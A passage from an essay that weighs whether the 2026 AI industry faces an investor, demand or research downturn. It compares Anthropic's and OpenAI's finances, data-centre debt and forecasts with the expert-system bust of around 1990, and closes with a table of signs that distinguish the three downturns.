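Comparing commitments with revenue overstates the problem in one way, because Anthropic needs computing power to earn the revenue, and some of the new capacity will replace what it now buys at higher prices. But revenue also has to cover salaries and other expenses. The company seems able to afford a considerable slowdown in growth, but not a complete stop, even if it kept every customer. Expert-system vendors had the same problem on a much smaller scale when they hired for rapid growth but grew about 15 percent a year.

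### Why the old and new losses don't compare

Anthropic's operating loss was about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. The AI vendors that the Commerce Department surveyed lost 5 cents per dollar in 1989–92, and the listed ones 22 cents in 1988–93. On these figures alone, Anthropic seems to have been doing slightly better than the vendors of the supposed winter.

But those were net losses, which include interest, taxes and one-off financial gains and losses, most of which an operating loss leaves out. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, or about $1.37 per dollar of revenue, which looks far worse than the net loss of any group of vendors in 1990.

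That comparison is also misleading, because most of Anthropic's net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so does the right to its shares, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid nobody. A large part of Anthropic's net loss therefore came from investors' growing confidence in the company, which was never true of Symbolics's losses.

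The periods don't match either, because one is a single quarter at one fast-growing company and the others are several years at many slow-growing ones. The result also depends heavily on which company is chosen. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic lost about 62 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, even though Anthropic was profitable.

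### The case for a downturn

Most of the evidence for a downturn in 2026 concerns data centres and the money borrowed to build them. West (2026) told the US Senate banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $131 billion on data centres in the first quarter, 71 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year, which means an average of $190 billion in each remaining quarter.

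Gartner doubts that investment in data centres will pay off. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reports Gartner's estimate that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their investment and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. The firm expects them to earn no more than $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. As reported, the calculation seems too strict for the newest data centres, because one that opens in 2029 has hardly any time to recover its costs by 2030. But the expected revenue is only about half of the $7 trillion that Gartner expects the industry to spend, so the gap would be large even without the 12 percent return.

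The second worry is debt. By October, Mills writes, about a third of the money invested in AI infrastructure was borrowed, and lenders were becoming nervous. New AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell so far in price that they yielded more than 15 percent a year.

The September figure may be less informative than it seems, because these deals are huge and irregular. One, for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, raised about $27 billion. By December, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) was describing a "gargantuan" amount of new debt that had pushed bond prices down. Companies could evidently still borrow, but at a higher cost.

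Schmedders, a finance professor, is more concerned that apparently separate investments depend on the same few customers. Hyperion is expected to have $1.12 available for every $1 it owes its lenders, so a fall of about 11 percent in that cash would use up the margin. The payments rely on rent from Meta, which can leave when its leases come up for renewal every four years. If it leaves and the buildings sell for too little, Meta must cover part of the loss. When the rating agency S&P became more pessimistic about Meta, it also became more pessimistic about the debt on Hyperion and on a Meta data centre in Texas.

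CoreWeave is exposed in a similar way. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, and one of its loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it. Carnegie Group also depended on a few big customers, but it hadn't borrowed billions of dollars against their contracts.

Schmedders writes that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November, though AI shares rallied at the end of November. The reported telecoms loss of $2 trillion would be about $3.7 trillion in 2026 prices, which is similar, although the stock market as a whole is now much larger. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half during part of the period from June to mid-November. If share prices start falling again while sales keep growing, it will look a lot like an investor downturn.

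The evidence for a demand downturn is weaker. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the startup Reflection AI, thinks that businesses may need "a decade or two decades" to redesign their work around AI. Odlyzko made a similar point about the internet in 2002, saying that new technologies still took about ten years to spread widely. In May, Gartner (2026) found that organisations preferred small projects with modest gains and struggled to prove what their AI was worth. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies objecting to the price of AI. These problems could slow growth, but they don't show that use has fallen, and Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent in the quarter after the Axios article.

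### The case against

Warnings of a crash have been frequent and, so far, wrong. Dan Greenhaus, an investment strategist quoted by Ma, complained that for three years traders had treated every new sign of weakness as proof that the boom was over, only for shares to reach new highs. He thought results from chip suppliers such as Taiwan Semiconductor still indicated strong demand, but he saw CoreWeave as one of the riskiest parts of the boom and did not expect every AI company to keep raising money as interest rates rose.

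False alarms are weak evidence that the next alarm will also be false, since a boom that ends in a crash usually has several of them first. Anthropic's costs are a better reason to doubt that there is already a glut. In 2001 carriers had vast amounts of unused fibre. In 2026 Anthropic was paying extra for computing power at short notice, which a customer would be unlikely to do if data centres were empty. Shortages can end quickly, though. During the telecoms boom that produced the unused fibre, the analyst Jack Grubman predicted that bandwidth would be "chronically scarce".

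In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to the economy and to financial stability "moderate". But they said the boom could last only if AI companies met investors' high expectations for earnings.

In the 1980s, market researchers expected several times more revenue than AI vendors ever earned. Todd, who writes about the future of AI, checked more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that most of those from the previous 18 months had been too low. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The companies had reached a rate of $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario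 of exceptionally fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The technology also improved faster than people expected. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Expert systems never improved that much in a year. Their makers kept running into the same limits, such as the cost of keeping rules up to date, whereas several limits that people saw in language models in 2024 were gone two years later.

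Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results and found that most were close. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026 is more than twice the July rate and may turn out too high.

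Investors and companies could also lose money if revenue grows more slowly than they now expect, even if it stays far above what anyone expected in early 2025. Investors in 2026 bought shares at prices that reflected the growth of 2025 and 2026, and companies signed data centre contracts on the assumption that this growth would continue. INPUT went wrong in 1985 by making the same assumption about a boom year's growth.

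Todd's evidence is therefore much stronger against a demand downturn than against an investor downturn. Paid use would fall sharply only if customers stopped buying something that is still improving quickly and getting cheaper. An investor downturn only requires the industry to have built or borrowed too much, and nobody will know whether it has until more of the data centres have opened.

### A very wide label

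In the 1990s vendors avoided the name "AI", which made the market look smaller than it was. People now apply the name more broadly, which has the opposite effect. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, observes that technology journalists used to call working products "machine learning" and kept "artificial intelligence" for the future, but that since about 2022 people have called all of it AI. Karpf's example is a journalist who tried to live without AI for 48 hours and gave up e-mail because Gmail filters spam with machine learning, although nobody would have called a spam filter AI in 2011.

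Counting investment made ahead of customer demand can greatly increase market estimates. Gartner forecasts worldwide AI spending of $2.59 trillion in 2026, more than 25 times the $100 billion annual rate at which OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. *Gartner sees AI spending hit USD $2.59 trillion in 2026* (Tarre, 2026) reports that most of that spending comes from technology companies, not from businesses that want to use AI. Infrastructure accounts for $1.43 trillion, up from $976 billion in 2025. A company that builds data centres for future customers adds to the total long before those customers pay for anything.

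Consumer products can also distort estimates of AI spending. IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* lists phones and personal computers with built-in AI among the reasons for the growth in spending. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million phones a year at $1,000 each, and one year adds a chip that can run a small language model. An analyst who counts AI phones at their full price will record $1 billion of new AI spending, although people are buying the same number of phones at the same price. If the company later stops advertising them as AI phones, the analyst may record a $1 billion collapse, although sales still haven't changed.

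A future winter could therefore look much worse than it is. In an investor downturn, companies would have good reason to stop calling their products AI, as vendors did around 1990, and spam filters and phone cameras would again be described as ordinary software. To find out whether AI itself is shrinking, an analyst would need to choose a list of products beforehand and track them under whatever names the vendors use, as with Neuron Data's rules products.

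The name "artificial intelligence" may also make disappointment more likely. In his column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that applying it to large language models leads customers to expect abilities the models lack. This matters less as the models gain those abilities, but customers who bought because of the name, and not because they wanted a particular product, might be the first to leave.

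### Telling the three downturns apart

*The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) lists four questions still open in the market in July: how fully customers would use the new data centres, whether the centres would generate cash, whether lenders would absorb all the debt, and whether the sites would get electricity. The table includes some of these and adds indicators for customers and research.

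| Sign | Investor downturn | Demand downturn | Research downturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices and borrowing costs | Shares fall; lenders charge more or refuse | The same, once sales figures come out | Little change at first |
| Amount of work customers pay AI to do | Keeps growing | Falls for several quarters | Keeps growing |
| Use of data centres | New ones stand partly empty while total use rises | Total use falls, including in older ones | Less computing power goes to experiments |
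| Existing business customers | Renew, often at lower prices | Cancel or cut back, even after price cuts | Renew |
| Research budgets and hiring | Fall at companies that run short of money | Fall later | Fall first |

Analysts can't tell a fall in investment from a fall in demand by looking at revenue alone. If prices halve while use grows by 60 percent, revenue falls by 20 percent. They also need figures for volume, such as the amount of text that models process for paying customers or the number of tasks they complete.

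Those figures would still exclude companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. This is the modern equivalent of internal development, which made up nearly two-thirds of the American AI market in 1993. If sales at OpenAI and Anthropic fell while rented and privately owned AI chips stayed in use, customers would probably have moved to cheaper models. If the chips also fell idle, and rental prices dropped without attracting new users, a fall in demand would be the more likely explanation.

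A research downturn may be harder to see than it was in 1988. The federal government paid for three-quarters of American AI research in the early 1990s, so historians can look up the budgets. Since then, as Senator notes, many researchers have moved from universities to companies. These companies' research budgets depend on the same investors who pay for the data centres, so an investor downturn could affect research funding much faster than the vendors' losses of 1986 affected DARPA's. The clearest signs would be fewer research jobs and a smaller share of computing power for experiments at companies whose sales were still growing.
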